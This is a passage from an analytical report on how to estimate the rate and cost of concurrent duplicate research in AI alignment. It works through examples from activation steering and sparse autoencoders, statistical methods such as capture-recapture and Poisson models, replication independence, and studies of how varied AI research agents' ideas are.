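| *AxBench*; *Steering LLMs?* | January 2025 and May 2026 | 16 months | Reply |

### Why the usual searches struggle

Teams have given the same kind of vector many names. It is a "steering vector" in ActAdd and CAA, a "truthful direction" in ITI and a "control vector" in vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a blog post that applies RepE. Subtracting one average from another is called "mass mean shift" in ITI and "Mean Difference" in CAA. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) follows RepE in calling the field "representation engineering" and divides it into "representation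 reading", which finds a concept inside the model, and "representation control", which steers the model with it. A search for any one of these phrases would find only part of the literature.

One term can also refer to different techniques. "Task vector" already meant a direction in a model's weights when Hendel's team used it for activations, as they note in a footnote. A search for the term therefore returns papers on both techniques, though only the weight-based one changes the model permanently.

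Citation records for these papers are also flawed. CAA's first author is listed as Nina Panickssery on the current preprint but as Rimsky on the conference version (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). Zou and colleagues cite her forum posts under Rimsky, and the CAA preprint cites them under Panickssery, so a program that matches references by author would miss the overlap. ActAdd has changed its title since its first preprint, and its later versions test more models. Someone who reads only the current version could wrongly conclude that Panickssery's team misdescribed it when they wrote that it had only been tested on GPT-2-XL.

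Filling in a short form for each paper solves much of the naming problem. The form should record which texts the researchers contrasted, how they computed the vector, where they inserted it, whether they added or substituted it, and what they wanted to change. Judges can then compare the forms without seeing the names.

Differences in tasks are harder to overcome, because two successful results may support different claims. ActAdd's success in steering GPT-2-XL toward weddings is little evidence about whether ITI makes LLaMA more truthful. Both results support the general idea that adding a difference vector shifts a model's output, but neither is a check on the other's numbers. A useful test is to count the combinations of model and task that both papers tried. ITI and the original ActAdd post share none, while the function-vector and task-vector papers share at least four.

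Results on the same benchmark may still not be comparable. ITI and RepE both report gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. ITI's headline score is for answers the model writes itself, whereas RepE's figure is for multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice version, ITI raised Alpaca's accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9%.

Differences in steering strength, $\alpha$, complicate every comparison. A larger $\alpha$ usually changes the behaviour more but damages the text, and each team decides how much damage to accept. In the tests of ITI, the score rose with strength and then fell. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength of CAA after seeing the quality of the writing drop. Two papers that report different gains may therefore be using the same method at different strengths.

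### Methods side by side

*AxBench* dealt with these problems by running many methods on the same models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with the same list of concepts. A language model gives each steered answer a mark from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

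An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and any mark of zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into unreadable text.

Asking the model for the concept in the prompt steered it better than any other method, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive. The difference between two averages did best at the separate task of recognising whether a text contains a concept.

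Some of this was already visible in 2023. In Li and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised the truthful-and-informative score to 49.5%, while ITI alone reached 43.5% and the two together reached 51.4%. The CAA results were more favourable to steering. For the 13B model, the vector alone raised the target behaviour more than an instruction alone in four of seven cases, and adding the vector to the instruction helped in five. But these scores measure the probability of choosing an answer letter, and Panickssery and colleagues say that a better prompt might have done as well as steering.

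The finding on SAEs is less settled. *AxBench* took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so a latent with a misleading description could score badly even if another latent would have steered the model well. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to *AxBench*, used its ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and found settings in which SAEs beat the simple methods. It also prints randomly chosen examples of the steered text as a check for obvious flaws in the benchmark, though at strengths selected to make the effect visible. The reply tests one model and does not show that SAEs usually win.

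## From detected pairs to a rate

The SAE and steering tables contain pairs that researchers already discuss, so counting them can't show how common duplication is. A rate needs a denominator and an estimate of the duplicates the searches missed.

### What to divide by

Suppose a hypothetical collection contains 2,000 papers that all appeared within one window, so any two of them could be concurrent duplicates. They form $2000 \times 1999/2 = 1{,}999{,}000$ pairs, of which 400 are duplicates, and no paper belongs to more than one duplicate pair. The same researchers dropped 500 other projects, 150 of them because another team had published the same idea first. The published projects took eight person-months on average, but the 400 repeats took only four.

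| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of pairs are duplicates? | 400 of 1,999,000 | 0.02% |
| What share of papers have a duplicate? | 800 of 2,000 | 40% |
| What share of papers repeat an earlier one? | 400 of 2,000 | 20% |
| What share of all projects, published or not, repeat another? | 550 of 2,500 | 22% |
| What share of the person-months behind the papers went into repeats? | 1,600 of 16,000 | 10% |

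All five rates describe the same events. The pair rate is useful for planning how much judges will have to read, but it makes duplication look negligible. The project rate is closest to what most people mean when they ask how common duplication is, but it is the hardest to get because it requires counting projects that never became papers.

Pairs also have to be sorted into groups before anyone counts papers. Five teams with the same idea produce ten pairs, so 400 pairs could come from 40 groups of five. In that case only 200 papers (10%) have a duplicate, and 160 (8%) repeat an earlier one. Kim and colleagues call their 18,417 candidates "papers" in one sentence and "paper pairs" in another, and the number of papers could differ by a factor of two depending on which is correct.

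The share of papers with a duplicate also depends on the size of the collection. With the same pair rate of 0.02%, a collection of 1,000 papers would contain 100 duplicate pairs, and 20% of its papers would have a duplicate instead of 40%. A field's duplication rate per paper can therefore double when the field doubles in size, if the new papers address the same problems. Doron-Arad and Mossel held their comparison pool at a fixed size to avoid a similar effect. In a side analysis of AI preprints, they let the pool grow with the literature, and matched text rose from about 0.12% to 0.34% of a paper, but they treat that result as only a rough check. A fixed pool works less well for counting duplicates, because a random half of the papers contains only half of each paper's possible partners. Using the whole collection and reporting its size is better.

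Denominators explain much of the spread in the published figures for other fields, which Clancy brings together.

| Population | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in Hagstrom's 1966 survey | Lost priority at least once in their career | 63% |
| The same scientists | Had already lost it on their current project | 1.2% |
| Proteins in structural biology, 1999–2017 | Independent teams worked on the same one | 2.9% |
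| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the word in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012, later granted | Led to a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

Clancy converts the 1.2% into a rate of about 2.5% per project by assuming that people were, on average, halfway through their work and that the risk stayed constant. That fits the career figure if a typical respondent had done about 39 projects. But the 1.2% represents only about 23 of 1,947 people. It also misses overtaken projects that people had already abandoned, so the true rate could be higher.

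The protein figure comes from an earlier version of Hill and Stein's study. The later version found that 5% of projects were in races. The two numbers nearly agree, because if 2.9 of every 100 proteins attract two teams, 5.8 of 102.9 projects are in races, or 5.6%. The figure for new words probably overstates independent discovery, because it includes authors who used the same new word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible.

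### Estimating from a sample of pairs

Two million pairs are too many to read, but judges can read a sample from each level of similarity and scale up the results. The table uses the same invented collection, with the pairs split into three bands by a text or citation score.

| Band | Pairs | Judged | Duplicates found | Estimated total | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 2,000 | 200 | 30 | 300 | 210 to 410 |
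| Fairly similar | 20,000 | 400 | 2 | 100 | 30 to 360 |
| All others | 1,977,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 11,900 |

The estimate is 400 duplicates, but the last row could ruin it. If a share $p$ of the pairs in that band are duplicates, the chance of finding none in 500 is $(1-p)^{500}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about

$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

and 0.6% of 1,977,000 is about 11,900. That many duplicates would give the average paper 12 of them, which nobody would believe, but the sample can't exclude it.

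A larger sample is not a practical remedy. To get the upper limit down to 100 duplicates, judges would have to read about 59,000 pairs and find no duplicates, which would take roughly 9,900 hours at ten minutes per pair. Also, each pair in the sample of 500 stands for almost 4,000 others, so if a judge wrongly accepted one, the estimate would rise from 400 to about 4,350.

Random sampling therefore works for the bands where duplicates are fairly common but not for the band where they are rare. The investigator can shrink that band by moving pairs out of it based on other evidence, such as a shared rare reference or an acknowledgement of concurrent work. Reading a random sample of the remaining pairs mostly serves to catch gross errors.

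The sample also has to be random within each band. Kim and colleagues hand-checked only candidates with more than 300 citations, so we can't safely scale their result up to the full list, where it would give about 7,800 independent discoveries.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture can estimate how many duplicates two searches both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

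Suppose the search of papers finds 60 confirmed duplicates and a survey of researchers finds 40, with 24 on both lists. The paper search has found 24 of the survey's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all duplicates, then its own 60 are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 76 different duplicates, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The 95% limits on that total, allowing only for chance, are roughly 80 and 120.

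This relies on the two lists being independent, meaning that a duplicate on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Well-known duplicates probably break this rule, since they are easier to find in papers and easier to remember in a survey. Suppose there are really 150 duplicates, 50 prominent and 100 obscure:

| | Real total | Found in papers | Found by survey | Expected on both |
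|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 40 | 28 | 22.4 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 12 | 2.4 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 40 | 24.8 |

The lists have almost the same sizes and overlap as those in the first example, so the formula again gives about 97 and misses a third of the 150 duplicates. The estimate is too low when the lists tend to include the same cases. Estimating each group separately and adding the results would recover the 150, if the investigator knew which duplicates were prominent and had enough of each kind.

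The estimate is too high when the lists tend to catch different cases, as they would if respondents mostly reported projects they had dropped, which a paper search can never find. Missing unpublished work in the paper search doesn't bias the estimate as long as the survey is equally likely to reach every duplicate, published or not. It does bias the estimate when the survey misses the same projects, for example because the people who dropped them have left the field.

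Matching errors also affect the estimate. A survey answer such as "another group was doing the same probing trick" may refer to a pair that is already on the paper list under two formal titles. If the investigator misses four of the 24 shared cases, the estimate rises to 120. False duplicates raise it too. If ten of the 60 pairs from papers aren't real and the survey didn't name them, the correct estimate is 83. Both lists should therefore cover the same period and use the same definition, and the same judges should confirm the pairs on both.

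Citation searches and text searches are a poor pair of lists because they miss some of the same papers. A paper search and the questionnaire described earlier are a better combination.

### The Poisson model

Researchers can also estimate the number of repeats from the pattern of single and double discoveries alone. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples go untouched, 368 are reached by one person, 184 by two, and 80 by three or more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted this model to historical lists of multiples.

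The mathematical form is the Poisson distribution. If each problem attracts $\lambda$ successful projects on average, the share of problems with exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Doubles should then be $\lambda/2$ times as common as singles, and triples $\lambda/3$ times as common as doubles. Suppose a search finds 100 discoveries that one team made and 20 that two teams made. Since $20/100 = \lambda/2$, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the model predicts $20 \times 0.4/3 \approx 3$ triples. That makes $100 + 40 + 9 = 149$ finished projects. One project in each double and two in each triple are repeats, so $20 + 6 = 26$ projects, about 17% of the total, are repeats.

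The model also implies that about 250 problems remain unsolved, but this estimate is unreliable. Simonton simulated versions of the model with communication between scientists and unequal chances of success. These versions produced similar numbers of doubles and triples but different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that discoveries of the same thing aren't independent, because news of one discourages people still working on it. They preferred a model in which each discovery makes another less likely. This objection is serious for alignment research, where a forum post can reach most of the people working on a topic within days. Some of them will stop, so the number of finished doubles will understate how many teams had started.

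Fashion has the opposite effect. The Poisson model gives every problem the same average, but a popular problem may attract dozens of teams while similar problems attract none. In structural biology, where the records are unusually complete, the busiest group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, according to Clancy. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four sets of multiples: Merton's 264, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 of their own from a citation database. In all four, discoveries with many finders were more common than the Poisson model predicts.

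Li, Lin and Wu's own set is the weakest evidence of the four because it counts papers as the same discovery when they displace the same earlier work in later citations, as Church and Turing both displaced Gödel. This is a looser test than requiring the same problem and approach. Merton's and Simonton's lists depend on what historians noticed. The protein set avoids both difficulties, so it is the best reason to doubt a single average.

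An unequal field can look exactly like an equal one if the investigator counts only singles and doubles. The right-hand column below shows a hypothetical field with 60 fashionable problems averaging two successful projects each, and about 1,000 others averaging 0.09.

| Discoveries made by | One average for all problems | 60 fashionable problems |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 100 | 100 |
| Two teams | 20 | 20 |
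| Three teams | 3 | 11 |
| Four or more teams | 0 | 9 |
| Repeats as a share of finished projects | 17% | 34% |

Counting the triples would separate the two cases. An investigator who finds 11 where the model predicts three should abandon the 17%.

The model also assumes a fixed stock of problems, all available from the start. Fashion breaks this assumption too, because a new method creates new problems that become visible to everybody at once. For example, nobody could work on shrinkage in SAEs until people were training SAEs, and then several teams worked on it in the same few months.

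### Submissions that vanish

All these estimates depend on which work remains visible. Besides searching for simultaneous pairs, Huang traced the 24,900 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025. Only 7,167 (28.8%) reappeared as a preprint or in another indexed venue.

That percentage is probably too high. In the same paper, Huang matched ICLR submissions to Semantic Scholar records and found all but 8,270 of the 36,113. Even if ICLR had rejected all 8,270, they would be 33% of the rejections. Huang doesn't reconcile the two figures. Part of the gap may come from Semantic Scholar records that describe only the ICLR submission itself. More may come from papers that were retitled and published elsewhere, since a program that matches titles would miss them.

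The difference has a large effect on a search for pairs, because a pair can be found only if both papers remain. If submissions disappear at random, the lower figure means 23% of all ICLR submissions are lost, leaving 59% of the pairs. The higher figure means 49% are lost, leaving 26%.

The losses are unlikely to be random. A reviewer who has just read a paper with the same idea may mark the next one down for lack of novelty, and its authors then have less reason to try again. If so, duplicates would be more likely than other papers to go unpublished, and a rate based on published work would be too low. An investigator can test this by including rejected ICLR submissions in the collection and comparing the rate with and without them. Projects that were never submitted would still be missing.

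### The missing rate for alignment

There appears to be no published rate of concurrent duplication for alignment research. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement in AI for *IdeaTaste*, which tests whether language models propose the kinds of research that people go on to do. To set a human standard, they measured how much papers from January to August 2026 overlapped with one another in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research.

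A language model summarised each abstract under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan). A second step compared each paper with its five most similar neighbours and recorded, for each heading, whether any neighbour matched. Rare matches received more weight. The weighted share of headings with a match ranged from 10.5% in automated research to 13.9% in world models.

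The 14% figure isn't a duplication rate, even for those four areas. A paper can match one neighbour on its problem and another on its research plan, so there could be no duplicates at all. The same comparisons could produce a list of candidates if Zhong and colleagues counted only cases in which one neighbour matched on both problem and approach. Somebody would then have to remove pairs with a shared author and check the dates.

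A small study could estimate the missing rate by sampling papers instead of pairs. The investigator would draw papers at random and search hard for duplicates of each, which avoids the band of two million unlikely pairs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) measures research practices, not duplication, but the study could reuse its sampling design. Its protocol calls for at least 30 papers, drawn at random from four sub-areas (training from human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness), with two people coding each paper. A pilot covers ten papers with one coder.

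Thirty papers would produce a number, but not a useful one.

| Papers sampled | 95% limits if 10% have a duplicate | Upper limit if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5% to 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17% | 3% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 15% | 1.5% |

The rates from other fields are mostly between 2% and 6%, so the study should at least be able to show whether alignment's rate is far higher. That requires a sample of at least about 100. Distinguishing a true rate of 3% from one of 10% with any confidence takes about 200.

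The minimum study would work like this:

1. List one year's alignment projects, including preprints, forum posts and laboratory pages, and merge the versions of each project.
2. Draw 100 projects at random, in proportion to the size of each sub-area.
3. For each, collect the 20 closest candidates by references and text from 120 days before to 120 days after, leaving out the same team's work.
4. Have two blinded judges apply the questions about problem and mechanism, with a third to settle disagreements, then check the dates of the accepted pairs.
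5. Ask the authors of all 100 projects whether they know of a near-identical one, and add any that the search missed.

Step 4 involves 2,000 pairs. At five minutes each, that is about 170 hours for each of the two judges, and less if they can reject most pairs from the abstracts.

The judges should also record the size of each group of duplicates, so that the investigator can convert between the share of projects that have a duplicate and the share that are repeats. A sampled project in a group of $g$ counts as $(g-1)/g$ of a repeat. If eight of the 100 sampled projects are in pairs and two are in groups of five, 10% have a duplicate and $(8 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.8)/100 = 5.6\%$ are repeats.

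## Separating wasted effort from useful replication

A duplication rate measures how often teams repeat one another's work, but not how much effort the repetition wastes. To estimate the waste, an investigator has to ask what the second team's months of work added and what the team could have done instead.

### A cost account

Let $A$ be what the second team would probably have achieved by spending the same months on its best alternative project. The loss from the duplicate is then

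$$\text{loss} = A - (I + C + E + U)$$

Here $I$ is insurance, the extra chance that at least one team solves the problem. $C$ is the value of confirming the first team's result, and $E$ is the value of extending it to new models or settings. $U$ is faster understanding, because people who have built a method can usually use it sooner than people who have only read about it. If the sum in brackets is larger than $A$, the duplicate was a good use of time.

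One rough way to compare contributions is by the time someone would have needed to make each one on purpose. Suppose a second team spent eight person-months on its project, five of them before the first team's paper came out, and could have worked on an equally promising project instead.

| Entry | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Best alternative use of the time ($A$) | 8 |
| Insurance ($I$), now that the first team has succeeded | 0 |
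| Confirmation ($C$) | 2 |
| Test on a larger model ($E$) | 1.5 |
| Faster understanding ($U$) | 1 |
| Loss | 3.5 |

The duplicate was worth a little over half of what the researchers gave up to do it. If the alternative project had been only half as promising, $A$ would be 4 and the duplicate would have produced a net gain of half a month. Because the result depends heavily on $A$, which papers don't record, the questionnaire for researchers should also ask what they would have worked on otherwise.

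The estimate of wasted effort also depends on the date from which it is counted. Suppose the confirmation and the larger test both came from the last three months. If the team had stopped when the first paper appeared, it would have spent five months and kept only its understanding, worth one month. That loss of four months is slightly more than it lost by finishing. Finishing was therefore worthwhile, even though the project as a whole lost time. Earlier disclosure by the first team could have saved some of the first five months, but a rule of dropping overtaken projects would have slightly increased the loss. Teams can also merge when one overtakes the other, as the two Matryoshka teams did.

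Lost citations don't belong in the account. They show how scientists divide the credit for a result, not how much anyone learned.

### Insurance against failure

Before either team has succeeded, the second one does provide insurance. If two independent attempts each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.3)^2 = 0.51$$

The second attempt adds 21 percentage points. On a different, equally valuable problem, the same team would have added 30. The nine-point difference is the chance that both teams succeed ($0.3^2$), in which case the second solves nothing new. The second success would make up the whole difference only if its confirmation and other contributions were worth as much as the original solution.

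Duplication makes more sense when one problem matters much more than the next best. If each team has a 30% chance of solving the problem it works on, a second attempt is the better choice when the problem is worth at least $1/(1-0.3) \approx 1.4$ times as much as the alternative. If the chance is 90%, the problem would have to be worth ten times as much.

These figures assume that the two attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Concurrent duplicates use essentially the same approach, so an approach that can't work will defeat both teams. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach is sound, and each team has a 60% chance of making a sound approach work. One team still succeeds 30% of the time, but two succeed only

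$$0.5 \times (1-0.4^2) = 0.42$$

of the time. The second team now adds 12 points, not 21. Two teams that attack one problem in different ways provide better insurance than two that have the same idea.

### What a second positive result adds

Repeated confirmation similarly has diminishing returns. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a test of it has 80% power (an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true) and a 20% false-positive rate. A positive result is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent positive result raises the probability to 94% (odds of 16:1), and a third raises it to 98%.

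If both teams' work has the same flaw, such as a bug in shared code, the second result was bound to match the first, and the probability stays at 80%. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. The left column of the table gives the chance that the second result repeats the first; otherwise, the second result is independent.

| Chance that the second result only repeats the first | Probability after two positives |
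|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% |

An independent second test would disagree with a first positive result 32% of the time. The probability would then fall back to 50%, so a conflicting duplicate can change people's beliefs more than an agreeing one.

Unpublished negative results can cancel this benefit. Suppose five independent teams test the claim. Two get positive results and publish, and three get negative results and don't. A reader who sees only the two papers will give the claim a 94% probability of being true, but would give it 20% after seeing all five results. Two published duplicates are therefore strong evidence only if few other teams tested the claim without publishing.

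Studies can repeatedly agree on a result that is wrong. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* examines this with a mathematical model of scientists who choose between competing theories. In the model, the rate at which results reproduce does not causally affect which theory the community ends up holding, though the two may be correlated, depending on the scientists' research strategies.

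### Evidence on independence

The best large test of whether independence matters comes from biomedicine. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with a large set of robot-run experiments and counted it as replicated if the effect went in the same direction. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time.

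Among claims whose effects held across different experimental conditions, those that mostly rested on a single paper matched 60% of the time, 19% more often than chance. Claims averaging about seven supporting papers matched 45.5% more often than chance. Claims with more support were more reliable, but 89% of the claims appeared in only one paper.

For 2,493 claims with several papers behind them, Danchev and colleagues measured how independent the papers were. Their score for a claim with $n$ papers is

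$$1 - \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps between pairs of papers}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where each overlap is a Jaccard overlap of authors, methods or references. If a claim has three papers and the only shared authors give one pair an overlap of 0.5, its social independence is $1 - 0.5/3 \approx 0.83$. They measured centralisation separately, by how unevenly the papers were spread among the authors.

| Property of the papers behind a claim | Odds of replication, highest value compared with lowest | 95% interval |
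|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | 6.3 times | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independent methods | 6.3 times | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independent references | 5.5 times | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralised around a few authors | 0.36 times | 0.27 to 0.48 |

The rows overlap because groups that share authors also tend to share methods and reading. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, the amount of support and centralisation accounted for most of the other effects. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

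They also found that two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time otherwise. Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since a laboratory often reuses the same cells and doses. But if the extra agreement reflected greater accuracy, claims from overlapping teams should have replicated better, and they replicated worse.

This evidence is observational, so centralisation may not itself cause the weaker results. The outcome measure is also crude, since it records only the direction of an effect, and the robots' data contain errors. The evidence still supports the assumption behind the second calculation, that papers from connected teams are worth less together than the same number from unconnected teams.

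### Alignment teams and what they share

No similar measurement appears to exist for alignment research, where teams often share mentors, code and models. An investigator can still record what each pair of projects shared and which errors that could cause.

| Shared element | Error that both teams could make | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | The same weak baseline, or the same idea of what counts as success | Someone outside the group chooses the test |
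| Code library | The same bug | Rewrite the key step from its written description |
| Language model | A finding that holds only for that model | Repeat the test on another developer's model |
| Benchmark | The same flaw in the scoring | Use a second measure |
| Automatic judge | The same preference for certain answers | People rate a sample |

Author lists would miss much of a mentor's influence on separate teams. If two papers have four authors each, including one mentor in common, they share one of seven authors, and their social independence on Danchev's measure is 0.86. But that mentor may have suggested the idea, the model and the test to both teams. If the mentor had advised both teams without being an author, the score would be 1, the maximum.

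Among the earlier examples, the function-vector and task-vector papers are a good replication for GPT-J, the model both used. The two Matryoshka teams used different models, but they made the same assumption about small sparse autoencoders, so their agreement could not test it.

Centralisation can also help, because a mentor who knows about both projects can stop the second one early or point it towards a different model. This reduces wasted effort but makes the remaining results less independent. Danchev and colleagues describe the same trade-off in biomedicine, where repeated collaborations are more productive but less reliable.

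### Racing, understanding and unpublished failures

Economists usually analyse parallel research as a race in which each team considers its own expected reward. In the example with a 30% chance per team, suppose that two successful teams split the credit for a solution. The second team expects $0.21 + 0.09/2 = 0.255$ of the credit, although it raises the chance of a solution by only 0.21. If the alternative problem is worth 80% as much, working on it would produce an expected value of 0.24. The team gets more expected credit by joining the race, but research as a whole would gain more from the alternative. The same conflict arises whenever the alternative is worth between 70% and 85% of the popular problem.

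This argument predicts too many teams on fashionable problems and too few on others. However, it depends on how researchers see the race. Those who overestimate the risk of losing, as Hill and Stein's respondents did, may instead avoid crowded problems. The argument also leaves out what the second team contributes when both succeed.

Some people who study scientific progress argue that none of the second team's effort is wasted. They say that a team needs almost no time to understand a discovery it made itself, and that further discoveries are more likely when two teams understand a result deeply, partly because the teams will try to differentiate themselves. Duplicates can also show what a discovery required. For example, only one of the two Matryoshka teams cited the paper on nested dropout, so that paper was probably not essential.

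The understanding a second team gains is a real benefit, but the argument overstates it. If a competent outsider could learn the method from the paper in two weeks, a second team that spent five months on the same work gained only what those two weeks would have taught it, plus whatever it learned that the paper leaves out. This unwritten knowledge may be valuable when a method is hard to get working, but it is unlikely to justify months of work on a method as simple as adding a steering vector.

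Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that machine learning has become inefficient because so many people work on the same problems. They consider unpublished failures a larger source of waste than parallel successes such as GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed independently at about the same time. A method that doesn't beat existing ones is hard to publish, so other teams spend time and computing power on similar methods without knowing the outcome. The paper contains no estimate of how often this happens.

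The insurance example shows why publishing failures is useful. After one team fails, the chance that the approach is sound falls from 50% to about 29%, and the next team's chance of success falls from 30% to 17%. After two failures, the next team's chance of success is 8%. If nobody publishes, the third team will start with an estimate of 30%, almost four times too high. One failure shouldn't close a question, though, since an approach with a 17% chance of success may still be worth trying on an important problem.

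Researchers may have a reason not to publish failures, since doing so helps their competitors. According to Karl and colleagues, a 2021 game-theoretic study by Bobtcheff and others found that publishing negative results can benefit both society and the researchers when the competition isn't winner-takes-all. Karl and colleagues also suggest registering studies before they begin, as other sciences do, but say that this has not caught on in machine learning, partly because projects change direction quickly.

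### Do AI research agents repeat one another?

AI research agents are language models that use tools in a loop to search the literature, propose ideas and run experiments. Their time is much cheaper than people's, which changes how to count wasted effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put an agent's running cost at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. But people still need a long time to check the output. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced within weeks. For agents, $A$ should therefore include the other results that reviewers could have checked in the time they spent on a duplicate.

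Several studies from 2026 measure how varied the agents' ideas are. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, combined five ways of generating ideas with five language models. They gave each combination sets of five related papers and asked for a novel idea, collecting 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They then compared the ideas' text embeddings and keywords with those of human papers.

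| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two items in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the following year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were more alike than human papers in all of the 12 broad fields except mathematics. Ideas from different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers, so switching models did not fully restore the variety. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the larger one, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest set of ideas.

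The second row of the table overstates the difference. The human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers, so they would naturally lie further from the centre of all five than ideas written with all five in view. An average distance also can't show how many ideas were near-identical, so it can't be used to count duplicates.

The *IdeaTaste* benchmark comes closer to that count. Zhong and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared them with human papers from 2026 and with one another. The diversity score is roughly the reverse of the overlap measured among human papers, so a higher score means less overlap. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85%. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when it was given only the name of the research area, meaning most of each proposal's content also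 appeared in another. Agents that were assigned topics and could see earlier proposals scored 53% with the same model and 81% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The proposals rarely matched what people went on to do. Averaged over models and areas, they reached 26% of the human level of agreement on which papers to cite and 18% on ideas. Agreement levelled off far below the human level even with populations of agents up to 17 times larger. Blinded experts rated the proposals that no human paper shared lowest, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than neglected opportunities.

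Agents do sometimes anticipate human work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 ideas from each of 30 well-cited conference papers. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 (14%) contained at least one contribution that later papers established and earlier ones had not. This doesn't contradict the low scores in *IdeaTaste*, because the starting papers were on busy topics and an idea needed to share only one contribution with later work to count.

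In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use to reject already published ideas. They rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 new-looking proposals, then hid each original among up to 19 similar papers. They also included 400 ideas of the kind that researchers later carried out, which a check should accept. Among the seven existing checks, those that caught more copies also tended to reject more of the good ideas. The team's own check, which compares individual claims, caught 97% of the copies and rejected 1.5% of the good ideas. A real literature is far larger than 20 papers, so recall would probably be lower in practice. No check of this kind can detect a project that another team's agents are running at the same time.

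### Two proofs from one model

This has already happened in cryptography. In Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Peter Hall describes two preprints on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting a coded message into two readable copies. The problem was to find an efficient scheme that was secure without extra assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted their solutions three hours and 18 minutes apart. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

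Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month. Ragavan ran the model for two hours at a time, checking its progress and then redirecting it, while Ananth and Sahai used a custom system in which models propose and criticise solutions. A friend of Ragavan's recognised the overlap before either paper was public, and the authors have since discussed combining the papers.

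Two separate teams worked on the same problem and neither paper could have drawn on the other, so this is a concurrent duplicate if the proofs take essentially the same approach. It is weaker as a replication because both teams relied on the same model, which might make the same subtle mistake twice. The shared model matters less for a proof than for an experiment, since other cryptographers can check each step. Two cryptographers who looked at the papers found the results convincing, although neither paper had been peer reviewed.

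The speed also affects the timing test. Ragavan said his idea was only two weeks and a day old. So when teams do theoretical work with such a model, a gap of several weeks may no longer show that the second team worked independently.

Knowledge of a rival's work can also spread through the company that runs the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, posted results on equations of fluid flow the day before OpenAI announced a related result. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after it had heard of his progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its model. An outside investigator could not settle this from papers and dates, and would need OpenAI's internal records.

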